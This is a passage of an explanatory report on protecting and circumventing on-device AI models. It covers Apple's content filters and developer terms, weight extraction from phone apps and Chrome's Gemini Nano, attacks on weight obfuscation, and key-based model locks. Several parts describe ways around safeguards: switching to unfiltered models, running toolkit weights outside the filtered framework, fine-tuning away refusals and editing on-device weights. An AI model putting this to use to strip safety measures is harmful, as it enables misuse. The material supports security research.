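Apple's staff apologised on the forum and said they were working to reduce the errors. They asked developers to send the prompts that had failed, along with their language and region settings, which influence the filters. Some developers were already considering other solutions, and the one who had tested the personal journal considered switching to a downloaded model whenever Apple's refused. Apple's filters would then have no effect on the requests they had blocked.

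### The permissive setting

Apple also lets developers relax the filters through a setting called permissive content transformations, which is meant for apps that work on existing text, such as news summarisers. An Apple employee on the forum recommended it to the frustrated developers as a way to "turn the guardrails off", but warned that this is not appropriate for every app and that the model may still refuse some requests.

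The setting works only when the app asks for ordinary text. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reports that, according to Apple's documentation, the filters behave as they do by default when the app uses guided generation. The snooker app could therefore get a paragraph about Judd Trump, but not the structured data it needed to display a player card.

A policy engine is supposed to check requests regardless of what the app developer does, but the permissive setting is an exception. The developer chooses it in the app's code, so users can't turn it on themselves. An app that uses it still has the model's trained refusals and any checks the developer has added. Beyond those, Apple relies on its contract with the developer.

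### The developer agreement

Developers must accept Apple's Developer Program License Agreement before using its tools. In the October 2025 version, Apple (2025) requires anyone who uses the framework to follow a separate list of acceptable use requirements and "to maintain reasonable guardrails supporting" them. The current 2026 version repeats this duty in almost the same words. Apple may update the list, so it can forbid new uses without renegotiating the contract.

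NVIDIA's old guardrail clause ended the licence of anyone who disabled a guardrail in the model. Apple's clause requires more, because a developer who leaves Apple's filters on can still breach it by failing to add reasonable checks. The clause also has no exception for the permissive setting. But it doesn't define "reasonable", so a firm whose diary app has careful instructions and a tested classifier would have a good argument that it had complied, even if a few users managed to get a diagnosis.

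The current version of the agreement also forbids developers from prompting Apple's software in ways that they know, or reasonably should know, will generate unlawful or harmful content. They may not use the output of an Apple model to train another AI model. They also may not decrypt, modify or reverse engineer Apple's software, a ban that would cover most attempts to extract the weights from a phone.

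Medical apps must also meet the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators. If an app needs regulatory approval, developers may market it only for the approved use. Developers need Apple's written permission to use its software or services for sensitive health information that identifies a person. A diagnosis app could break these rules even if it never triggered a filter.

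The agreement also bars developers from using Apple's models "programmatically", meaning from other software, except where Apple expressly permits it. Apple provides a command-line tool for the Mac that lets other programs on the same computer use the model. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes a similar restriction from the tool's legal notice and asks whether an app for the public may use the tool. Developers may still need permission to use the tool this way, even though Apple provides it.

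Apple's contract avoids some weaknesses of open-weight licences. Every company that publishes an app through Apple's program has accepted the contract by ticking a box or clicking a button, so Apple doesn't have to enforce its terms against someone who never saw them.

People who use the apps agree to fewer restrictions. Apple has separate terms for Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features on its devices, and people accept them simply by using the features. Apple reserves the right to restrict, suspend or end access for abusive or illegal use. In deciding what counts as unreasonable use, it may consider how frequent and how complex someone's requests are. Frequency and complexity could reveal an automated program making thousands of requests, but not one person asking for a diagnosis.

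### From a breach to a removed app

When somebody breaches an open-weight licence, the model's developer can do little except complain or sue. Apple can also act through its control of app distribution. An iPhone app needs a digital signature backed by an Apple certificate before it can be installed or submitted to the App Store. Apple reviews the app before selling it and requires developers to submit each update for review. Under the agreement, Apple may reject an app for any reason, even if it meets all the published requirements.

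If the firm changed its diary into a diagnosis app, Apple could reject the update, or remove the app from the store if it discovered the change later. Apple could also revoke the firm's certificates, which the agreement allows after a breach of any term. According to the agreement, an app on a Mac may stop running if Apple revokes its certificate. Apple therefore has several ways to restrict use, whereas Google claims a power in its Gemma terms to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" without describing a mechanism.

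All of them depend on Apple finding out about a breach. The agreement forbids developers to hide features from reviewers, and a reviewer who opened the diary app could ask it about a rash. But the review happens before the public uses the app, and can cover only a few of the things people will type. Collecting users' prompts would undermine the privacy Apple promises them, so Apple would probably have to rely on complaints, press reports and the developer's own advertising.

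Apple's power over the app is also broader than its power over the model. If the firm replaced Apple's model with a downloaded one, Apple's filters and the framework's acceptable use requirements would no longer apply. But the firm would still need Apple's approval to sell the diary in the App Store and have to follow the rules on medical products. These requirements may give a company that wants to sell an iPhone app a stronger reason to avoid diagnosis than anything in the model.

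### Fine-tuning with adapters

Developers who wanted to fine-tune Apple's 2025 model had to train an adapter. *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple's guide to its training toolkit, called for a Mac with Apple's own processors and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. Apple estimated that 100 to 1,000 examples would teach the model a basic task and that a complex one would take at least 5,000. Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, roughly a fifth the size of the compressed model, so Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server and have each phone download only the one it needed.

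Anyone in Apple's developer program could train an adapter and test it privately. To include one in a published app, they had to ask Apple for an entitlement, a permission attached to a particular capability. Apple could therefore know which companies were shipping adapted models, and the agreement lets it withhold or revoke entitlements. Most open-weight developers have no comparable list of who fine-tunes their models.

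Apple recommended adapters for uses that included making the model follow "a specific style, format, or policy". The firm with the diary could have used one to strengthen its rule against diagnosis. But experiments with open-weight models have shown that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. Apple told developers to test every adapter for safety, and its training data format included special fields for improving safety.

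The filters should survive this kind of fine-tuning because they are separate from the language model. Apple's documentation, as quoted in *foundation models custom adapters*, supports this reading. An app that loads the model with an adapter also chooses a guardrails setting, which would have little purpose if the filters did not apply to adapted models.

That doesn't show how well the filters work on an adapted model's answers. An adapter can give the model an unusual style or format, and an output filter may be less accurate on text unlike its training data. A good test would be to send the same harmful prompts to the original and adapted models with the default filters on, and count separately what each model refused and what the filters blocked. Separate counts matter most if a developer chooses the permissive setting for an adapted model, because the app then depends on whatever refusals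 survive the training and on the checks the developer promised to maintain.

### The end of adapters in iOS 27

Each adapter worked with only one version of Apple's model, so developers had to download a new toolkit and retrain their adapters whenever Apple changed the model. An adapter that weakened the model's refusals would therefore also stop working after the next change unless somebody retrained it.

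Apple added a contractual duty to this technical limit in its October 2025 agreement, which required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model. Apple warned that an app could otherwise become incompatible with the operating system. Apple may remove incompatible apps from the store.

Apple then ended support for adapters. According to its guide, version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and doesn't work with iOS 27 or the matching systems for Apple's other devices. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked about a new version, and a respondent, evidently an Apple employee, replied that "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer describes the toolkit as deprecated and recommends Core AI, a newer framework, to developers who want more customisation.

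Neither reply gives a reason. Apple had already warned in its guide that adapters had "steep requirements" and didn't suit every app, so the need to keep retraining them may have been reason enough. The decision also removed the official way to fine-tune the model on devices that run iOS 27. Developers can still write instructions and supply tools, but these don't alter the model's refusals.

The current agreement partly reflects the change. AppleMagazine reported after Apple's 2026 developer conference that the company had moved its AI terms into a new subsection and updated its rules on access to its models.

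| | October 2025 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the acceptable use requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to maintain reasonable guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| Models covered | "the model" that the framework accesses | "a model" that the framework accesses |
| Duty to keep adapters compatible | Yes | No |

Apple probably changed "the model" to "a model" because it now offers developers more than one. The 2026 agreement still defines an adapter and counts use through one as use of the framework. This may be leftover wording, but it keeps the rules in place for adapters on devices that haven't updated to iOS 27.

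The toolkit also weakened Apple's control over the 2025 model. Training an adapter requires the original weights, so Apple included a copy of the model in each toolkit. Its guide shows developers how to run this copy on a Mac or a Linux machine. The filters are part of the framework on Apple's devices, so they probably do not check a model running under Linux. Anyone could obtain the toolkit by joining the developer program and accepting the terms. For those developers, the main barrier to unfiltered use was a contract, however well Apple had protected the copy on the phone.

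## Extracting model weights from phones and apps

Apple gave developers a separate copy of its 2025 model's weights in the training toolkit. Most companies that put a model on a phone don't supply one, so anyone who wants the weights has to extract them from the device or the app.

### Why weights on a device are exposed

To run a model, a processor multiplies numbers representing the user's request by the weights. Ordinary phone hardware can't do this with encrypted weights, so a program has to decrypt them first, and a readable copy stays in memory while the model runs. A company controls the machine holding that copy when the model runs on its own server, but a phone belongs to somebody else.

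A phone's operating system normally stops the owner from looking into an app's memory, but the owner can get around this by using an unrestricted phone or running the app on a simulated one. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider such attacks practical on the attacker's own equipment. Spying on a model while it runs on a stranger's phone is harder, but someone who only wants the weights doesn't need to do that. Every phone with the app usually has the same weights, so extracting them once is enough.

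Some models are easier to extract. *Breaking SafetyCore* describes how the model inside SafetyCore, a Google component that classifies content on Android phones, was recovered by examining stored files without running the component. The paper adds that encrypting the model file would not have been enough to protect it, because somebody with full access to the device can capture a model as it loads.

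### Encryption, obfuscation and binding a model to one app

Encryption works well against a person who has only the file. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, examined the encryption Apple offers developers for their own models in iPhone apps. Apple's server sends the key when the app first runs, and a heavily obfuscated Apple system handles the key and the decryption. Pastuszak, a security consultant, could not decrypt the file but was able to send inputs to the model through the running app and read its predictions. Pastuszak could therefore use somebody else's model, but had no copy to retrain or move to another device.

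Obfuscation makes a model harder to recognise or understand. A developer can rename its parts, add layers that do nothing useful, or turn the whole model into program code so that no separate model file exists. Huang and colleagues report that one such tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attack could extract, from 98.8% to 52.5%, while using 28% more memory. They also point out that all obfuscation is limited because the disguised model has to give the same answers as the original, so everything needed to compute those answers must come together while it runs.

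App-bound authorisation ties a model to one app. In MMGuard, the example Huang and colleagues describe, the model gives correct answers only with a key derived partly from the app's digital signature. If a thief moves the model to another app, its predictions become useless. The software also checks at start-up that nobody has altered the model. MMGuard worked on 37 of the 43 apps its developers tried and added about half a second to start-up time.

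The weakness is that the phone generates the key, checks the model and restores the weights, all using code that its owner can study and alter. Suppose the company with the small assistant wants it to answer only inside a hospital's app. If the assistant ran on the company's server, the company could block requests from any other app. On a phone, the owner can alter the code that does the blocking. Huang and colleagues list this dependence on client-side code as an open problem.

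### What surveys of apps have found

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), by Sun, Sun and colleagues, was the first large study of the subject. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, of which 1,468 had AI models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could extract them by downloading and unpacking the app. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese sample.

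The researchers then chose 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models and tried a simple attack: searching the running app's memory for a readable copy of the model. They could get the AI feature to work in only 29 apps, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). The other 53 apps provide no evidence about whether encryption works, because their models never ran.

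Those 18 successes affected 347 apps. Many app makers buy face recognition and similar features from the same few suppliers, so one recovered model can be used in dozens of products. One loan app had encrypted its models twice, and the attack still recovered them. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked. Five replied, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

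Later studies have been larger. The 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes one that analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, and an automated tool, DeMistify, that reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%). Reuse matters more than extraction for enforcing limits on use, because an extracted model does no harm if nobody can run it.

Other results suggest that extraction can still be difficult. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to mark models so that owners can recognise stolen copies, reports that Sun and colleagues' method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models tested from several apps. This doesn't show that protection has improved much, because the original attack had already failed on 11 of 29 apps and both samples are small. One lasting obstacle is that developers often write their own decryption code, which a general-purpose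 tool may not recognise.

Large companies also leave some models readable. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems, counting copies on different systems separately. They found readable weights in 368 of them (32%). They also took 155 compiled models that standard developer tools could not open and converted them to load and make predictions on a desktop computer. These were small models for tasks such as sorting text messages and suggesting widgets. The study does not discuss the language model behind Apple's Foundation Models framework, so it does not show how well Apple protects that model.

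Nearly all this research concerns models that recognise faces, read bank cards or sort messages. These models have no trained refusals, and the main worries are commercial loss and helping fraudsters fool face checks. Huang and colleagues say that security research on language models that run on phones has barely begun.

### Hiding part of a model in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can hide decrypted weights from the phone's owner. Running the whole model inside one is difficult because these environments have little memory and usually cannot use the phone's graphics chip, which does the arithmetic much faster.

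That obstacle may be shrinking. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM, a research system that runs an entire language model in the protected part of an Arm chip and gives it access to the phone's AI accelerator. Users wait 5% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer and 1% to 5% longer for later words. A company shipping an assistant could probably accept these delays. The larger problem is that no widely adopted software lets developers do this across different phones, chips and model formats.

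Most designs therefore protect only part of the model. Some keep a few sensitive layers inside the protected environment and run the rest outside it. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested existing designs for splitting a model between protected and unprotected hardware, and found that they had exploitable weaknesses. It proposes dividing the model before training. The developer starts from a public model, trains separate layers on the private data and protects those layers, so that the exposed part contains nothing secret.

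Other designs expose the heavy layers only in scrambled form. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 4. The protected environment multiplies the weight by 5 and gives the graphics chip the result, 15. The chip multiplies 15 by the input and returns 60, which the protected environment divides by 5 to get the correct answer, 12. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that the phone's owner can observe everything on the graphics chip. In this example, the owner would see the scrambled weight, 15, but not the original weight, 3.

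Real schemes scramble large tables of weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the scrambling in seven published schemes follows a single formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π.

W is the original table and W̃ is the scrambled version that the owner can see. S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a simple pattern across the whole table, D multiplies each column by its own number, and Π shuffles the columns. Most of the schemes use only one of these operations. All four must take little computation to undo, and they do, because the protected environment has to undo them every time the model runs.

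Operations this simple also preserve much of the original information. If a column contains 2, 4 and 6, multiplying it by 5 gives 10, 20 and 30, which are in the same proportions. Many companies build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most weights only slightly. The public model then has a very similar column, perhaps 2, 4 and 5.9, and an attacker can match the two. S makes too few changes to hide the resemblance, and L adds too simple a pattern.

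Zhou and colleagues tested an attack based on this weakness against five published schemes and against the full formula. They used four models of 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, each fine-tuned for classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The attacker had the scrambled weights, the public original model and a set of labelled examples at most 1% of the size of the original training set. In the last step, the attacker fine-tuned the reconstructed model on those examples.

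| What the attacker starts with | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 63% |
| The public model and the scrambled weights | About 90% |
| The company's actual weights | 91% |

The scrambling thus hid almost nothing of practical value from this attacker. It had looked effective in simpler tests, in which the attacker runs the damaged copy as it is, but those tests are little guide to what happens when an attacker tries to repair it. Huang and colleagues reported that one of the schemes, NNSplitter, reduced an unauthorised copy's accuracy to 10% by protecting just 0.002% of the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models protected by NNSplitter averaged about 40% accuracy when the researchers used the scrambled weights directly, and 90.5% after the full attack.

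Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger scrambling that mixes the columns. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62%, about the same as starting from the public model alone. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, and an attack designed for the new scheme might do better.

The attack requires a public model related to the protected one. If a company trained its assistant from scratch and never published a similar version, the attacker would have no columns to compare. If the company fine-tuned a public model, a person who wants a forbidden diagnosis may have little reason to steal the result, because the public model probably has much of the same medical knowledge and anyone can download it.

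### Gemini Nano outside Chrome

The best-documented extraction of a large on-device language model is of Gemini Nano, Google's model for phones and personal computers. Google told Android Authority that it has offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that the large weights.bin file on users' computers is Gemini Nano. On Android phones, a system component called AICore supplies the safety filters, according to Google's *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite*. Like Apple's, these filters are therefore part of the platform rather than the weights.

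Several people have posted copies of Gemini Nano on Hugging Face, but a copy of the weights may not be enough to run the model. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* contains 3.24 billion weights taken from a test version of Chrome released in June 2024. Converting them to a common format took more than seven hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The posting includes no program to run the model and, according to its description, lacks other necessary parts, so it shows that somebody copied the weights in readable form but doesn't show that the copy worked.

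QuietImpostor posted a second conversion, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, and predicted that it "should" be easier to run as a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models. At Johntaber's request, a volunteer tried to repackage it for ordinary computers (*QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*), but standard tools could not identify the type of model because the accompanying description left it out. Another version, *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied*, presents the weights as a Gemma model and includes a file in a format that many people use to run models at home. The list of files doesn't show whether the model gives sensible answers.

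There is better evidence that one copy ran outside Chrome. In *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, the user wave-on-discord reported that the model loads through MediaPipe, a Google library that developers can use in their own programs. The user first expected the model to be incoherent, but later added that it seemed to have had some training to follow instructions, which suggests that it produced readable text. The post contains no test results.

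None of the postings describes breaking encryption. Chrome stores the model as a file on the user's disk, so obtaining the weights may have been mostly a matter of copying that file. Running the copy has probably become easier too. In *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, Google announced that it was giving outside developers direct access to the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome.

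Google can improve the model and its protection in later versions, and Google's *Model management in Chrome* says that the browser regularly checks for model updates. These updates don't reach the copies on Hugging Face. Anyone who wants the newest model has to extract it again, but an old copy keeps working as long as somebody has software that can run it.

### From extraction to fine-tuning

If somebody extracts the company's encrypted assistant and runs it on a laptop, the policy engine stays on the phone, and only the model's trained refusal prevents it from giving a diagnosis. Fine-tuning should remove that refusal as cheaply as it has in open-weight models, since it works the same way however the weights were obtained.

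Developers usually convert a model for phones into a format that supports running it but not training it, so anyone who extracts the model may have to rebuild a trainable version before fine-tuning it. Huang and colleagues describe tools that do this, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one conversion framework succeeded with 92.6% of 244 real models in Google's mobile format. Companies also compress models to fit them on a phone, but Agyemang and colleagues note that compressed weights are just as readable.

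A phone's owner might also be able to change a model without taking it off the phone. On a simulated iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes in the weights of a small model that helps decide which suggestions to show, which reversed its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. They saw no sign that the system checked the weights before using them, although a restart restored the original file. They did not try this with a language model, but if one had the same gap, the phone's owner could weaken its refusals while the filters kept running.

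Researchers have demonstrated each part of the route from a protected model to an unrestricted one, but on different models.

| Model | Weights obtained from a product | Ran outside the product | Further training | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's small models (Agyemang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, 155 on a desktop computer | No | They had none |
| Gemini Nano (wave-on-discord) | Yes | Reported, without test results | Not shown | Not shown |
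| Partly protected models (Zhou and colleagues) | Approximately, in a laboratory test | Yes | Yes, to restore accuracy | Not tested |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No, Meta had published them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues come closest to showing extraction and fine-tuning together, because their attack needs both. But they fine-tuned classifiers to recover lost accuracy, and those classifiers had no refusals to remove. Hugging Face lists two "finetunes" of the Gemini Nano copy posted by wave-on-discord, but that label only records how models on the site are related and doesn't prove that anyone trained the model further.

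The lack of a demonstration should give the company little reassurance. The uncertain step is getting an unfamiliar model to run and train outside its original software, which may take a skilled person a lot of work. But only one person has to do it and share the result, and others can then download it without knowing how the extraction worked.

People may also have had little reason to try, because Gemini Nano is a small model and anyone who wants an unrestricted model of that size can start from an open-weight one. They would have more reason to try with a protected model that had an ability no open-weight model had. A company with such a model could keep it on its own server, run all of it in trusted hardware, or alter the weights so that a stolen copy works properly only with a secret key.

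## Models that work only with a key: AdaLoc and OML

Encryption keeps a stolen model unreadable until somebody captures it in memory. Anyone can read the weights of a keyed model, but some are wrong or missing, so the model gives useless answers until an authorised user supplies a secret key. If the company with the small assistant shipped a keyed model, a thief could copy the file to a laptop and run it, but would get nonsense. This lock remains in the weights when somebody extracts them, whereas a filter stays on the phone. Fine-tuning is harder to withstand than extraction, because a thief can use it to try to repair the damaged copy.

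The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) calls model locking a relatively small family of methods, much less developed than methods for verifying who owns a model after someone has taken it.

### Locking a model with four weights

AdaLoc (short for "adaptable lock") is the design proposed in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. The paper defines a key as a set of index-value pairs:

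κ = {(i, vᵢ) : i ∈ S}.

S is the list of protected positions in the model, and vᵢ is the correct weight at position i. Locking sets the weight at every position in S to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The key contains the correct weights, and unlocking writes them back into the model.

Suppose a tiny model turns four measurements of a patient into a risk score:

y = 5x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃ + 2x₄.

The company makes the first and third weights the key, so κ = {(1, 5), (3, −4)}. It distributes a locked model with the weights 0, 1, 0 and 2. For a patient with the measurements 2, 1, 1 and 3, the unlocked model gives 10 + 1 − 4 + 6 = 13, and the locked model gives 1 + 6 = 7.

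A thief who opens the locked file sees zeros in the first and third positions and can guess that those weights, a and b, are missing. If the thief knows that the correct score for this patient is 13, then 2a + 1 + b + 6 = 13, or 2a + b = 6. A second patient, with the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 0 and a correct score of −5, gives a + 3b = −7. Only a = 5 and b = −4 fit both equations, so the thief can rebuild the key from two labelled examples.

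A real network isn't linear and can have millions of missing weights, so a thief can't solve for them this neatly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. But the thief can fine-tune the model until its answers match the examples, which doesn't require recovering the original weights. Any values that give good answers will do, and the thief can change the rest of the model too.

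The examples could come from the thief's own records, or from a working copy if somebody with access to the hospital's app types in questions and saves the answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. A useful lock has to withstand refitting on either set of examples by people who can see every weight except those in the key.

### Earlier locks and refitting

HPNN (hardware-protected neural network), one of the best-known early designs, dates from 2020. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that HPNN gives each protected neuron a secret bit that determines whether the neuron's input changes sign. The developer trains the model with those bits in place and stores the bits in a chip.

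According to *Deep-Lock* (2020), a person with 10% of the training data could fine-tune a locked HPNN model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both have ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a later attack that recovered information about an HPNN key without reading it from the chip. The attack combined the model's weights and structure with the scores a working device returned for queries.

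*Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) describes a different design that resisted attack better. Attackers with 100 to 1,000 examples improved a stolen model, but its accuracy stayed well below what it reached with the correct key. That is a small amount of data, though, and accuracy rose when attackers had more.

Hiding more of the model makes refitting harder, but the lock then takes more resources to run. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) looked for a reasonable compromise that would withstand distillation and found none. It then abandoned keys and looked for a way to make the model's answers less useful to copy.

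### How AdaLoc chooses and updates its key

AdaLoc mainly addresses a problem that model owners cause themselves. Earlier locks are designed for models that stay the same after release. If the owner later fine-tunes the locked model for a new task, the training can adjust the visible weights to compensate for the missing ones. A refitting attack works the same way, but here the owner does it by accident and then distributes the result.

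AdaLoc chooses the key by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and taking the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest totals. In an image network, it does the same for filters, the groups of weights that detect visual patterns. Large weights have a strong effect on the output, so removing them does the most damage. They also tend to change most during fine-tuning, which makes them a good place to put updates.

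AdaLoc then confines every authorised update to the key. In symbols, it looks for new weights θ̃ that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵣ; θ̃), yᵣ), with θ̃ⱼ = θ*ⱼ for every j outside S.

L measures the error on each of n training examples, and θ* stands for the original weights. Suppose the company wants to adapt the four-weight model to a new hospital, where the best weights are 6, 1, −3 and 2. It sends the hospital a new key, {(1, 6), (3, −3)}. The public weights are still 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the update doesn't help a thief who has only those weights, and the company doesn't have to distribute the whole model again.

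Accuracy depends heavily on which neurons are updated. The researchers adapted the image classifier ResNet-152 to CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 categories, by updating only 5% of its neurons. It reached 88.88% accuracy with the neurons AdaLoc chose and 28.57% with neurons picked at random. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 87.35%.

The results for text were more mixed. AdaLoc slightly beat full fine-tuning on a question-answering task. But on TweetEval, a test of recognising sentiment in tweets, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full fine-tuning. That gap is too large to call the two methods equivalent, though an owner might accept it to keep the lock.

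The paper also gives a mathematical argument that removing the key disables the model. If locking removes a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers, the main term in the paper's bound on how much the output can vary shrinks to at most (1 − α)^L of its former size. With α at 5% and ten layers, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But a classifier whose scores all shrank by the same proportion would still rank the categories in the same order, so this argument alone can't show that the locked model is useless, and the case for AdaLoc has to rest on its experiments.

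### Accuracy after updates and after an attack

The researchers tested three image classifiers (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-V2) and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). The image datasets included clothing and flower species, and the text tasks included classifying film reviews by sentiment. All the tasks were classification, so none required a model to generate text.

With no updates, the lock worked as intended. When the researchers removed the key from a Vision Transformer, another type of image classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 25.3% on a news-sorting task with four categories, where guessing scores 25%.

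The main experiment examined whether the lock survives authorised updates. The researchers locked a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, fine-tuned it for three new datasets and then tested it without the key. They compared AdaLoc with three earlier schemes. AdvParams makes harmful changes to selected weights, and CoreLocker disables influential channels. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) alters a few weights and keeps the original values in protected hardware.

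| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 1% |

After an update, the models with earlier locks were 76.26% to 93.40% accurate without a key, while AdaLoc's stayed at the level of guessing. The experiment didn't include any attacks on the models. An owner using an older scheme could lock the model again after each update, so the table shows AdaLoc's advantage over older schemes only when the owner doesn't do this.

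A separate experiment tested an attacker who had the locked AdaLoc model and up to 20% of the relevant training data. After fine-tuning the model, the attacker reached at most 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.88% for authorised users. The attacker's highest accuracy was 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 91.26% and 92.60% for authorised users.

These figures are encouraging but surprisingly low. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this attacker had up to 10,000 labelled images. In the HPNN test, half that share of the data was enough to reach 78.53%. The difference may mean that AdaLoc is a much better lock, or that the attacker used a poor method. A thief could also discard the locked weights and fine-tune a public image model instead. A lock can therefore at most remove the advantage of having the stolen weights, since it can't reduce what a thief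 could achieve without them.

AdaLoc's threat model assumes an attacker who can see every weight in the locked copy, knows the network's design and can modify the copy in any way. It excludes attacks on the hardware that holds the key. The researchers tested only fine-tuning, and rely on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker for distillation, pruning (removing less important parts of the network) and adapters. They also leave out attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses the key. This is a significant gap, because an attacker can tell from the zeros which weights are missing and from the selection rule that those weights were large.

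### Locks for large language models

The company's assistant writes text and has billions of weights, so results from image classifiers may not apply to it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* acknowledges this and suggests that generative models' abilities may be more spread out and their keys less stable.

Li and colleagues note that large models contain a lot of redundancy. They cite a study in which removing a quarter of the layers of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights reduced its performance only slightly. A lock that damages a few randomly chosen neurons might therefore hardly affect such a model.

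Their own design, LLA, targets the neurons that produce outliers, the few unusually large internal values that matter far more than the rest in a language model. LLA shuffles these neurons' outputs, and the key restores the correct order. Suppose two neurons produce 7 and 2, and the next step multiplies these by 3 and 1 and adds the results, giving 21 + 2 = 23. The company distributes the model with the multipliers swapped, so an unauthorised copy calculates 7 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 13. A chip with the key swaps the two values first and gets 2 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 23.

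A thief could try different orders for the few most important neurons and keep whichever worked best. LLA therefore mixes the neurons' values before shuffling them, so that each part of the key has a similar effect. Li and colleagues report that the lock withstood a broad range of attacks that search for the key by comparing the locked model's answers with those of an unlocked model. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computing needed.

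LLA also needs an AI chip with a small extra circuit that holds the key and reorders the values. A chip with the right key acts as a licence for the owner's models. A software update can't add that circuit to phones already in use, so the company could use LLA only if a chip maker agreed to build the circuit in.

A recent alternative lets anyone run the model without a key but tries to make it hard to change. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces parts of a language model with deeper structures that need more memory and computing to fine-tune and make the training less stable. This addresses fine-tuning directly, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the model unchanged.

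### KeyObf

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents KeyObf, which is designed to work on ordinary devices without protected hardware. KeyObf shrinks the output of selected layers and has a later layer enlarge it again. If a layer's output is a fifth of its proper size, a later layer must multiply it by 5. KeyObf splits that 5 into two factors, such as 0.25 and 20, and stores 0.25 in the model and 20 in an encrypted file for each user. The owner can therefore authorise a new user without changing the model.

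Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six small image classifiers, using CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly changed for authorised users, but average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Almost all of the delay came from KeyObf's other measures for disguising the model, since the key itself added only 0.33%.

They also tested whether someone with 100 labelled images could find the secret factors by trial and error. With ten factors, the search restored at least 90% of the original accuracy in all three attempts. With 44, all three attempts counted as failures, but the recovered models still averaged 52.6% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. With 88 or more, the search never came close to restoring 90% of the original accuracy.

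Having many factors may protect a model less than this suggests. KeyObf assigns a different factor to each channel of a layer, but multiplying the stored factor by the secret one gives the same product for all channels in the same place. If that product is 5, channels that store 0.25 and 0.125 have secret factors of 20 and 40. A thief who can read the stored factors therefore only has to find one product for each place. The tested models had ten such places, which would leave ten unknown numbers, and the search found that many every time. The thief would first have to extract the stored factors from KeyObf's disguised software, but an analysis tool recovered 48.9% of the protected models' weights.

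Each user has a different password, but every user's file contains the same secret factors, so one dishonest user could decrypt the factors and publish them. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users don't share their keys, and leave revoking keys to future work.

### OML and permission for each use

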